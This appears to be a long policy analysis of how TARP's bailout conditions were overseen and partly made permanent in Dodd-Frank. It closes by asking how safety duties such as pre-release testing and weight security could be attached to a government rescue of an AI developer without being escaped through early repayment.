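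Few of the later cases concerned the conditions on banks. The letter's four examples from the last quarter of 2023 all involved TARP money for housing. In one, Michigan prosecutors accused a demolition contractor of getting free dirt from contaminated sites and charging Detroit more than $1.5 million for it. SIGTARP was well equipped to investigate fraud, but the main disputes over pay, dividends and repayment concerned decisions that officials were legally free to make.

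TARP's main mortgage programme ended in April 2023. SIGTARP issued its last quarterly report, covering the final three months of that year, and then closed, as EESA required once the government had no TARP assets or insurance contracts left.

### Advice that Treasury took and advice it refused

The April 2009 law required Treasury to fix any deficiency SIGTARP identified or certify to Congress that no action was "necessary or appropriate". SIGTARP could therefore force Treasury to respond but not to adopt its recommendations. Even this requirement was unusual enough that Sims, in *SIGTARP and the Executive Legislative Clash*, examines whether it violated the constitutional separation of powers.

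The table shows what happened to eight pieces of advice. Two concern the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), TARP's main mortgage programme, which paid mortgage companies to reduce struggling homeowners' payments.

| Advice | Source | Treasury's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add transparency terms to the second-round rescue contracts | SIGTARP | Accepted | Citigroup and Bank of America had to report how they used the money |
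| Get better prices for the warrants | Panel | Accepted | Sales rose from 66% to 103% of the panel's estimates |
| Justify exceptions to the Special Master's pay guidelines | SIGTARP | Accepted | Most top employees' pay was still above the guideline in 2012 |
| Address the risk that borrowers' second mortgages posed to HAMP | Panel | Gave it more attention | HAMP still fell far short of its target |
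| Make all recipients report how they used the money | SIGTARP | Refused, then began an annual survey in 2010 | SIGTARP surveyed the banks itself |
| Set a clear target for HAMP | SIGTARP and panel | Had not set a new one by March 2011 | HAMP was on course to help at most 800,000 homeowners, not 3 to 4 million |
| Consider easier terms for small banks before the 9% dividend | SIGTARP | Refused at least one bank that asked | Treasury sold its stock in that bank at a loss of over $2 million |
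| Ask regulators about a bank's health before auctioning its shares | SIGTARP | Refused | Treasury lost $1.1 billion on the auctions, though not all because of this |

Treasury was more willing to accept advice that would raise its returns or improve its own paperwork, and it resisted demands that might burden the banks or expose a programme's weak results. Even the recommendations it accepted did not always change much. The Special Master's office, for example, agreed to explain its exceptions better but continued to make them.

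Treasury could avoid criticism without openly rejecting it, as it did with HAMP. The government first promised to help 3 to 4 million homeowners avoid foreclosure. Diamant recounts that Treasury later suggested this was the number who would be offered a trial. By late 2010 fewer than 520,000 homeowners had permanent help, and the programme had cancelled more trials than that. Barofsky objected when Treasury described the cancelled trials as a form of success.

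### Was publicity enough?

The panel thought its public criticism had worked. In its final report, which all five members approved, it said it had no doubt that oversight made TARP better and earned taxpayers more money. Its main example was the warrants, which had brought in $8.6 billion by March 2011. If Treasury had continued to get only 66% of what the panel estimated they were worth, it would have collected about $3 billion less.

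The panel deserves only some of the credit, because the later sales included large banks' warrants, which were easier to resell, and Treasury no longer had to sell quickly. The panel claims only that Treasury changed its approach "due in part" to the panel's work, which seems right.

Publicity seems to have had some influence in other cases too. Every bank answered SIGTARP's survey, although it was voluntary. In December 2010 Geithner told the panel at a hearing that he would reassess how much HAMP was likely to cost. Treasury had estimated $46 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, expected $12 billion.

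Critics complained that the overseers were second-guessing decisions that had turned out well. When SIGTARP accused Treasury of being less than open about its estimate of losses on AIG, a White House official responded, "Some people just don't like movies with happy endings". But a good result does not excuse a misleading estimate. The panel similarly pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office had reduced its estimate of TARP's total cost from $356 billion to $25 billion partly because the mortgage programmes had helped so few people. Diamant concludes that even overly aggressive oversight was better than the alternative.

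A more serious objection is that the overseers usually reported too late. SIGTARP published its AIG audit seven months after the March 2009 bonuses, and its audit of the banks' exits from TARP almost 22 months after Bank of America had repaid. The panel published its report on the exits in January 2010, a few weeks after Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup had repaid. It had been asking what banks were doing with the money since its first report, in December 2008, and concluded more than two years later that "the public will never know".

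The warrants were different because the panel reported while Treasury still had almost all of them to sell, and Treasury also wanted a higher price. SIGTARP's criticism of pay could also influence later decisions, because the Special Master issued new rulings every year. But Treasury cared more about keeping the firms able to repay, and the criticism had little effect.

The FDIC had more influence in the exit negotiations. It could not block Bank of America's repayment either, but the other regulators consulted it before they decided, and its pressure led the bank to sell far more stock than it had first proposed. SIGTARP learned about the negotiations from emails and interviews after the bank had left TARP, when it could only criticise the result.

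## Which rescue conditions became permanent law?

Congress made several of the rescue conditions permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that President Obama signed on 21 July 2010. The limits on dividends became stronger than TARP's, but most of the pay rules became weaker, and regulators never finished the rule on risky bonuses. Section 117 of the act also kept the largest TARP recipients under Federal Reserve supervision even if they gave up their status as bank holding companies. Regulators released one of them, Zions Bancorporation, in 2018.

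| Rescue measure | Permanent successor | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual shareholder vote on pay | Section 951 | In force, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed exempting most companies |
| Clawback of bonuses based on inaccurate figures | Section 954 | In force since 2023, in narrower form |
| Review of bonuses that encourage too much risk | Section 956 | No final rule |
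| Ban on severance pay | Non-binding shareholder vote on executives' payouts in a takeover (section 951) | In force, with the same proposed exemption |
| 2009 stress test | Regular tests of large banks | In force, but loosened |
| Treasury's consent for dividends and buybacks | Federal Reserve limits on payouts | In force |
| Ban on bonuses for the best-paid staff | None | |
| Special Master | None | |

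### The shareholder vote

Section 951 extended the vote on executive pay from TARP recipients to public companies generally. Boards could still ignore the result, and companies had to hold the vote only every three years instead of every year. The law itself required the votes to begin at shareholder meetings held after 21 January 2011.

Shareholders nearly always approve executive pay plans, but in April 2012 about 55% of the votes at Citigroup went against a plan that gave its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, about $15 million. The board forced Pandit out six months later, though it had other complaints about him.

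The evidence that these votes reduce pay is mixed. *Say Pays!* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) compared American companies where shareholders narrowly passed a proposal for regular pay votes, before the law required them, with companies where such a proposal narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. Adopting the vote raised a company's market value by about 5% but had little effect on how much executives earned or in what form. Correa and Lel (2016) found that, across 38 countries, chief executives' pay grew more slowly and followed performance more closely after countries passed laws on pay votes. But countries may pass these laws when the public is angry about pay, and that anger could restrain boards by itself. The American comparison is therefore more convincing on cause and effect, although it covers only companies whose shareholders were already pressing for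 a vote.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 81% of public companies from the shareholder vote on executive pay, according to LexBlog. The rest account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so most shares by value would still carry a vote. The existing rules stay in force until the SEC adopts a final version, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure*. Some exempt companies might keep the vote anyway. Before it existed, investors who disliked a pay plan often voted against the directors who had approved it, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026).

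### Clawbacks

Section 954 required the SEC to make listed companies recover bonuses based on faulty accounts. The SEC finished the rule in October 2022, twelve years after the law passed, and companies had until December 2023 to comply. If a company has to correct its published accounts, it must recover any excess incentive pay its executives received over the previous three years, even if they did nothing wrong.

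The permanent clawback rule, section 954, covers far more companies than TARP's did, but fewer people and fewer kinds of error. TARP's clawback applied to 25 people at each bank and to pay based on any seriously inaccurate measure of performance. Section 954 covers only executive officers, and only when the company restates its financial statements. At Wells Fargo, employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, a scandal that became public in 2016. The bank did not restate its financial statements, so section 954 would not have required it to recover any pay. Its board took back tens of millions of dollars under the bank's own policies.

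### The bonus rule that six agencies never finished

Section 956 could have had the greatest effect on bankers' pay. According to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), it requires regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to serious losses. The law covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, which would leave out most community banks that took TARP money.

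Congress required six agencies to jointly write a rule on incentive pay by April 2011. They proposed one that month and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2024). In 2016 they proposed a different version, which would have made senior executives at banks with more than $250 billion in assets wait at least four years for 60% of their incentive pay. An executive who earned a $5 million bonus would have had to wait for $3 million of it, and could have lost that money if the bank got into trouble in the meantime.

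Four of the agencies revived the 2016 text in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg said the proposal could not advance without all six agencies (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). In March 2025 the FDIC, under new leadership, withdrew from the proposal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The SEC then moved the rule to its long-term agenda (The Advisors' Blog, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025).

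GAO, the government's auditor, urged all six agencies in *Bank Regulation* (2025) to finish the work, and all six agreed. GAO's updates since then show little progress, and each agency can truthfully say that it is waiting for the others. In December 2025 the SEC told GAO that it could not act alone and that no further action was required. In February 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it was ready to resume work when all the others were. The Federal Reserve had nothing to report in March.

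GAO examined three banks that failed in early 2023. Their top executives had received about $130 million in stock awards since January 2021, and one of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. Two of the three, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, had joined TARP and left it in 2009. Incentive pay made up 86% of executives' pay at the failed banks and 83% at similar banks that survived, so it is unclear whether stricter rules on bonuses would have prevented the failures. Even if they had not, postponing the bonuses would have left more money to take back.

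Even without a section 956 rule, bank examiners can object to a pay plan under the general guidance on incentive pay that regulators issued in June 2010. Between 2017 and 2022, examiners reviewed executive pay at 15 of the 21 large banks GAO studied and raised concerns at eight. One concern involved the parent company of a bank that failed before the problem was fully fixed.

### Stress tests and dividends

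The Federal Reserve had less trouble making its 2009 stress test permanent, because it already supervised the banks and could write most of the rules itself. The 2009 target for common equity was 4% of risk-weighted assets, and ten of the 19 firms needed more capital. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion and that their common equity would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Definitions of capital have changed since 2009, but not enough to explain the improvement.

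From 2011 the Fed also used the tests to decide whether large banks could pay more to shareholders. In March 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan to raise its quarterly dividend from one cent a share to five cents. Treasury had sold its last Citigroup shares more than three years earlier, so no TARP condition could have stopped the increase.

In 2020 the Fed replaced these yearly decisions with an automatic rule. Each bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" on top of the basic minimum for common equity, and the Fed sets the buffer mainly by how much capital the bank would lose in the test. If the minimum is 4.5% and a bank's buffer is 4%, the total is 8.5%. If the bank's common equity falls to 7%, it can spend no more than 40% of a measure of its recent profit on dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses for executives. At 5.5%, it can spend nothing on them. The limit on bonuses is the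 closest thing in current law to TARP's bonus ban, but it applies only to a bank that is short of capital.

The Fed can also act more quickly than Treasury could under its contracts. In June 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it stopped share buybacks at all the large banks it tested and capped their dividends. Unlike Treasury in 2008, the Fed did not need the banks' consent, and the limits carried no stigma because they applied to every large bank.

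### Section 117 and the release of Zions

Section 117 was Congress's clearest attempt to stop rescued firms from escaping. The investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies in September 2008, which put them under Federal Reserve supervision. After the crisis, either could have sold or closed its bank and become an ordinary investment firm again. Section 117 prevents this. Bankers call it the "Hotel California" provision, after the Eagles song about a hotel whose guests can never leave. American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label* describes it as aimed at such investment banks.

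The provision covers any company that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and took part in the Capital Purchase Program, even if it has repaid its TARP money. If the company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as though regulators had formally identified it as a threat to the financial system. The company can appeal to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, but two thirds of the council's members, including the chair, must vote in its favor.

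The insurer MetLife was one of the 19 firms in the 2009 stress test but never took TARP money, so section 117 did not cover it. After MetLife gave up its status as a bank holding company in 2013, the council had to make the case that the company could threaten the financial system. It did so in December 2014, but a federal judge threw out the decision in 2016. If section 117 had applied, supervision would have continued by default, and MetLife would have had to persuade the council to end it.

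The provision covered Zions, a regional bank based in Utah that had about $51 billion in assets on the deciding date, just above the threshold. Zions had received $1.4 billion from TARP and repaid it in 2012, along with $253 million in dividends. Its chief executive, Harris Simmons, told Congress in 2015 that rules for banks above $50 billion had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and made it hire nearly 500 compliance, risk and audit staff, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018).

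In April 2018 Zions agreed to merge its holding company into its main bank, which held 99.7% of the group's assets. The next month Congress raised the general threshold for strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Zions had $66 billion in assets, so it would have escaped the strict rules by keeping its holding company, but section 117 would have reimposed them if it completed the merger. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) calls this result "counterintuitive".

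The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) granted Zions's appeal on 12 September. It found that Zions ranked last in systemic importance among 40 large institutions. The failure of its bank would have been among the largest in US history, but few other financial firms had lent Zions much, and the FDIC could have wound up the bank in the ordinary way. The OCC would also continue to supervise it.

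The council did close one possible loophole by ruling that section 117 covered any successor. The company left after the merger would be the bank, which had never been a holding company, so someone could have argued that it had not "ceased" to be one. The council reasoned that any firm could otherwise escape section 117 by merging into a subsidiary.

The release seems reasonable, and it shows that the provision could keep a firm under the same supervisor until regulators had examined it. But Congress had chosen the firms by their size on a single day. Silicon Valley Bank's parent also took TARP money but had far less than $50 billion in assets in 2010, so section 117 never covered it, even after it grew to about three times the size of Zions. At the firms it did cover, section 117 preserved only their supervisor and whatever rules that supervisor still applied, not TARP's limits on pay or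 dividends.

### The loosening of 2018 and 2025–26

Those rules have been weakened twice. The 2018 law freed many regional banks from the strictest standards and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed began stress-testing many of these banks only every other year. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that it had not yet taken a Fed stress test when it failed in March 2023. In the Fed's review of the failure, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, said the looser approach had weakened supervision. A stress test might have missed the problem anyway, because the bank lost money when interest rates rose and the Fed was testing banks against falling rates at the time.

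The second loosening came after groups representing the large banks sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more say over the stress tests. The Fed had announced that month that it would revise the tests, and it proposed changes in 2025. In February 2026 it froze banks' stress buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. Barr, who was still a governor, dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he argued that public comment on the models "would cause the tests to stagnate", and that the freeze showed this was already happening.

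The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6–1. The Fed will ask for comments on its scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's last two stress test results. If a bank's capital would fall by 3 percentage points in one test and 5 in the next, its buffer will be based on 4. If that bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, averaging will lower its capital requirement by $1 billion just after its risks have grown, but raise it when they shrink again. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

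Disclosing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them. But a bank that knows a model can also choose risks that the model underestimates, much as Duchin and Sosyura found TARP banks doing under the older capital rules.

Regulators have also relaxed a rule that makes the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe, and in March 2026 they proposed a broader revision of capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, says the programme matches rules to actual risks. In House testimony that June, Bowman (2026) said that many of the problems examiners had ordered banks to fix concerned procedures or paperwork and did not threaten the banks' safety. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*, reports that Barr warned the same week that lower capital and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high".

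### Were permanent rules worth more than the rescue terms?

On dividends and capital, the permanent rules have clearly been harder to escape than the rescue conditions. JPMorgan Chase escaped Treasury's dividend limit after less than eight months, and even if it had never repaid, the limit would have expired in October 2011. The stress tests have lasted more than fifteen years, and a bank cannot get out of them by repaying the government. The tests are looser than they were, but the 32 banks tested in 2026 were far better capitalised than the firms tested in 2009.

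On pay, the critics of Dodd-Frank have the better case. TARP banned bonuses for some people. The permanent rules cover many more firms but require much less of each: a shareholder vote that boards can ignore and a clawback that few companies will ever have to use.

The number of agencies that had to act explains part of the difference. The shareholder vote began within months because Congress had fixed the starting date and no agency had to act. The clawback required action by one agency and took twelve years, and the rule on risky bonuses, which requires six, still does not exist. Stress tests went more smoothly because the Fed already had a staff of supervisors, who kept examining the banks after Treasury had sold its shares, while the Special Master's work ended as the seven firms repaid.

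Timing also mattered, because Congress passed Dodd-Frank sixteen months after the AIG bonuses, when few politicians wanted to defend bankers' pay. Congress wrote the shareholder vote on pay into the act but left the limits on risky bonuses to regulators, who were still negotiating years after the anger had faded. Applying rules to all large banks or all listed companies also removed the incentive to repay rescue money quickly to escape them. But it gave companies that had never needed a rescue a reason to oppose the rules, which may be why the pay rules that survived were the ones that burdened companies least.

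## What does this record imply for safety conditions on a rescued AI firm?

If Treasury rescued an AI developer on TARP's terms, the developer could end its safety duties by repaying the money, even if it was about to release a dangerous new model. Nobody has yet had to write such a contract. Since November 2025, American politicians and AI companies have argued over whether the government should rescue AI firms, own part of them or promise to let them fail. They have argued mostly about money and less about safety.

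### From a "backstop" to a vote against rescues

OpenAI had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, far more than its revenue could cover. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance the chips in data centres. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes her and adds that OpenAI had already asked the White House for tax credits and loans. According to FedScoop, Friar wrote after a public outcry that the word "backstop" had "muddied" her point.

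David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Weeks later he posted that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that "We can't afford to go backwards." The two statements are compatible only if developers fail one at a time. A government willing to let one company go bankrupt might well step in if the whole industry were collapsing.

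OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

On 29 October 2026, thirteen House Democrats introduced a resolution against any rescue. Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led the effort. The resolution opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, debt guarantees and share purchases for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms that had invested in them. It is not binding (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

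The idea may still matter because Democrats won the House days later, and Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects Waters to chair the committee. Some conservatives like it too, and Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to adopt it.

### Government stakes in AI companies

President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in leading AI developers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake for months. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a much larger stake. His bill would impose a tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). The table compares these plans with the government's existing stake in the chipmaker Intel.

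| Arrangement | Government's share | What the company receives | Government's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel deal, August 2025 | 9.9% | Federal grants | Mostly cast as Intel's board recommends |
| OpenAI proposal, 2026 | 5% | No money | Undecided |
| Sanders bill, June 2026 | 50% | No money | Cast by an independent commission, which also names directors |

The OpenAI talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Neither AI plan is a rescue, since neither gives the company any cash.

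The Intel deal is the more useful precedent, because it released the company from some earlier conditions. Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel said when it announced the deal that the government would give up its right to claw back $2.2 billion of grants already paid, and its right to share in the resulting profits. An amended agreement also removed the construction milestones that Intel had to reach before collecting the rest of the grants, but kept limits on using the money for dividends and buybacks.

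TARP banks had to return the government's money to escape their conditions, whereas Intel escaped some of its conditions by giving the government shares. The government gained from the trade, as Intel's share price had risen nearly 400% by the time of the OpenAI talks. But that gain does not replace a promise to build a factory. Officials could likewise trade away an AI firm's safety duty for shares and truthfully report a gain for taxpayers.

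### Refuse, demand a share or set conditions

The fullest case for refusing every rescue is the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. It argues that companies seeking bailouts usually claim to be too important to lose and not to blame for their trouble, and that neither claim is true of AI companies. It says the industry is not vital to the economy or to national strategy, and that a technology company's collapse would not spread through the financial system as a bank's can. It also argues that a rescue would encourage the next round of reckless investment. TARP offers some support for this concern, because banks approved for the programme went on to make riskier loans.

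Later events have weakened the claim about strategy. The institute cites as hype a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI would write over 90% of code within six months. The forecast date was too early, but Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026).

The case against rescues doesn't depend on that claim, because bankruptcy doesn't destroy a valuable technology, and a new owner can keep running the models. Safety, however, depends heavily on who that owner is. A bankruptcy court mainly tries to get creditors paid, and the staff who tested and guarded the models may have left by the time of the sale. Casar and Waters would direct federal help to workers and retirees instead of companies. That may be fairer, but it leaves the safety of a bankrupt developer's models to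 whatever general law requires.

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also opposes bailouts but worries much more about contagion. Pension funds and life insurers have lent to data-centre projects through private credit funds. Chipmakers and cloud companies have invested in AI developers that then buy their products, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others. If this is right, the pressure for a rescue would be intense, and a promise made in October 2026 might not hold.

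Ramzanali therefore proposes, as a fallback, that any relief should bring the public a matching benefit, such as a government stake. The paper also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public computing service and funding research that companies stop paying for. The fallback is sensible but limited, because TARP suggests that taking shares alone would not restrain a rescued firm. Treasury made billions of dollars from its warrants, but they did nothing to restrain how banks behaved.

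The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants enforceable conditions on all federal support for AI, though it opposes using them to justify new subsidies. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes automatic clawbacks in proportion to the breach. If a company received $1 billion to create 1,000 jobs but created only 750, it would return $250 million. Compliance would be checked against independent data, such as wage records. Repeat offenders would repay everything with interest and get no more help.

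This would fix a weakness in TARP, where banks certified their own compliance with the pay limits and Treasury was slow to check. AI Now also cites the CHIPS Act as a warning. Officials preferred applicants that promised not to buy back shares but didn't require the promise, and the defence company BAE Systems won $35 million in the middle of a multibillion-dollar buyback programme. AI Now's conditions cover electricity, water, jobs, pay and public reporting, but not the safety of the AI models. An automatic clawback is harder to design for model safety, because there is no equivalent of a wage record to show how dangerous a model is.

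### Would a government stake weaken safety rules?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the Congressional Oversight Panel, fears that a government with shares in an AI developer would want to rescue it and go easy on its safety in the meantime, according to Quartz.

The government's direct financial incentive depends on the size of its stake. Suppose a safety delay cuts the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, or $20 billion. With a 5% stake, the government would lose $1 billion, which is trivial compared with the federal budget. With Sanders's 50%, it would lose $10 billion.

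Sanders would answer that the stake he proposes comes with control. The fund's commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says that one of the commission's seven members would represent expertise in AI safety and that the fund could not bail out AI companies. This design is much stronger than Treasury's passive stake in Citigroup. But the fund would also pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. Voters would notice if the commission slowed AI down and their payments fell as a result.

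A smaller stake could still distort decisions if the same officials handled both the investment and the safety rules. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor reported that Trump put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of the matter while Lutnick was also discussing how to structure government stakes in AI companies. No AI regulator in Washington has the independence that let the FDIC resist Bank of America's quick exit from TARP.

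TARP also offers some evidence for Warren's fear, because the tax guidance favoured Citigroup while Treasury was preparing to sell its shares in the bank. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want government shareholders partly as insurance against regulation.

### A $20 billion rescue on TARP's terms

Suppose Treasury buys $20 billion of preferred stock from a struggling AI developer in January. The contract copies TARP's financial terms and adds two safety duties. The developer must give outside experts three months to test each new model before release. It must also protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

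The developer owes Treasury dividends of $1 billion a year, rising to $1.8 billion after five years. Treasury also gets warrants to buy $3 billion of common stock.

By July the market has recovered, and the developer has finished training a model it expects to bring in $2 billion a month. Waiting for the testers would delay $6 billion of revenue. Under the October 2008 contract, the developer would have to sell $20 billion of new stock to repay Treasury in full. Under the February 2009 law, it could use money from any source, subject to its regulator's requirements. Even if officials applied the 1-for-2 rule, it would need only $10 billion of new common stock. If the developer were worth $200 billion, selling that much would reduce its existing owners' share by about 5%.

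The developer repays in August and releases the model the next day. Repayment ends both duties, so the outside testers never see the model. Treasury still holds its warrants, which become more valuable if the launch goes well. This timetable is plausible, since JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs repaid their TARP money in less than eight months.

The duties could also end without the firm repaying Treasury. Treasury could auction its preferred stock to private funds, as it did with 185 banks. It could exchange the stock under a different programme, much as Citigroup left the Special Master's oversight while Treasury still owned 27% of its shares. Or it could waive the duties in return for more shares, as in the Intel deal.

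Limits on pay would probably make the developer leave the rescue program sooner. TARP's pay rules gave bankers a personal reason to repay quickly, and at an AI developer some of the people whose pay was limited would also decide when to repay. In January 2026 Warren's office cited reports that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee. AI Now's conditions would cap senior executives' pay at $5 million, including stock, and ARRA's bonus ban would cover at least 25 people at a company with $20 billion of TARP money. A government that cared most about testing and security might do better to leave pay alone, or to let the pay limits end before the other conditions. That would be hard to defend to the public, as the AIG bonuses showed.

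Treasury might not strictly enforce the duties while they lasted. The developer could argue that every month of testing delayed repayment. Rescued companies won large pay packages from the Special Master by making the same argument about repayment.

### Letting the developer leave only after a safety test

Congress could instead forbid repayment until the developer passed a safety test, as regulators kept the largest banks in TARP until after the 2009 stress test. In the example, the developer could not repay in August unless outside experts had examined the new model and its security. The government would be using its power when the company most wanted permission to repay.

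An AI developer's pass would go out of date quickly. The bank stress test estimated losses over two years on loans that banks mostly already held, but a developer could pass in August, start training a more capable model in September and be under no obligation to have it tested. The exam would have to cover the company's procedures as well as its current models, and even good procedures can lapse once nobody is checking them.

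Officials might also lower the standard. The Federal Reserve relaxed its 1-for-2 rule within a month, even though it was a simple ratio. A safety test would require much more judgement, so officials could relax it more easily without anyone noticing. Publishing the standard in advance would help, because Congress and rival companies could see when officials departed from it.

Someone would also need the staff to run the test. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate, but in June 2026 officials told it to stop its similar work while they set up a voluntary review of new models, according to Semafor.

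A company that failed the test would keep Treasury's money and go on paying 5%. That is cheap capital for a risky developer, so the threat of having to stay in the program would motivate it to pass only if the program's duties were a burden.

### Duties that survive repayment

A second approach is to set duties that last for a fixed period, say ten years, whether or not the developer has repaid. TARP's warrants ran for ten years, and its ban on bonuses for time spent in the programme had no end date.

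The contract would have to define which models it covered. A duty to test models "trained with rescue money" would be almost useless, because the developer could say it had paid for the new model from its own revenue. A duty to test every model the developer began training before 2037 would be harder to evade, and would cover the one finished in July.

Safety conditions would also have to cover the developer's successors. Otherwise, the developer could move its next model into a new company that had never agreed to them. AI Now would apply its limits to a parent company and all its affiliates, and regulators similarly ruled in the case of Zions that section 117 of Dodd-Frank covered a merged firm.

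Enforcement is harder, because after repayment Treasury would hold no shares and collect no dividends. The government would need another way to penalize the company, and one option is a deposit. Suppose the developer had to leave $2 billion with Treasury for ten years and lost $500 million for each untested release. One untested release might still be worth it, since three months of early sales would bring in $6 billion. The penalty would have to be much larger. The CHIPS Act's rule on research with hostile foreign entities is a possible model, because it lets the government recover up to the full grant. A similar rule here would put $20 billion at risk.

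A later deal could remove even a well-drafted duty. The government can amend the contract it signed, and a company in trouble again might ask for relief as part of a second rescue. The right to enforce the duty would be harder to bargain away if it belonged to somebody else, such as an independent agency.

### Duties in general law

If a state or federal law already required testing and security from every large developer, a rescued company would still have those duties after repaying Treasury. It would also have had them before the rescue, so they would give it no reason to refuse the money or return it early.

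Some of this law already exists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

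These laws require less than the rescue contract in the example. A developer in California has to describe how it protects unreleased models and how it uses outside assessors, but it largely sets its own standard and does not have to wait three months for anyone's tests. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a model bringing in $2 billion a month would earn in about 20 minutes.

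State laws may not last either. Legis1 reports that the White House launched a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in federal court, and that by June a draft federal bill to create a uniform national framework was circulating in Congress. If such a law overrode state laws and required less, every developer would escape the stricter state requirements at once, without repaying any aid. Federal rules were weak in mid-2026. Trump's June order set up only a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models before release.

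### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The Federal Reserve could refuse to let a weak bank repay, but an AI developer has no such supervisor. The government can still restrict a company in which it owns no stake. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and let them return on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). But export controls are imprecise for this purpose, and they did not give officials the routine access to a company's records that bank examiners have.

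Safety is also harder to check than pay. A bonus leaves a record in the accounts, and a bank can recover one that was improperly paid. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, so the developer may not know that it has broken its duty, and no clawback can bring the copies back. Testers can show that a model will help build a weapon, but they cannot prove that it never will. These differences strengthen the case for inspections while the duty is in force, rather than reliance on penalties after the fact.

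The strongest AI developers might never sign a rescue contract. AI companies have had more ways to raise private money than banks had in October 2008. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, The Financial Express reported. Anthropic was not discussing a government stake, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*, and Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. In a general crash, private money might disappear for everyone. But if only one developer failed, a rescue contract would bind that company and not its stronger rivals, which might well have the more dangerous models. The rescued company would also complain, with some justification, that the required testing put it further behind.

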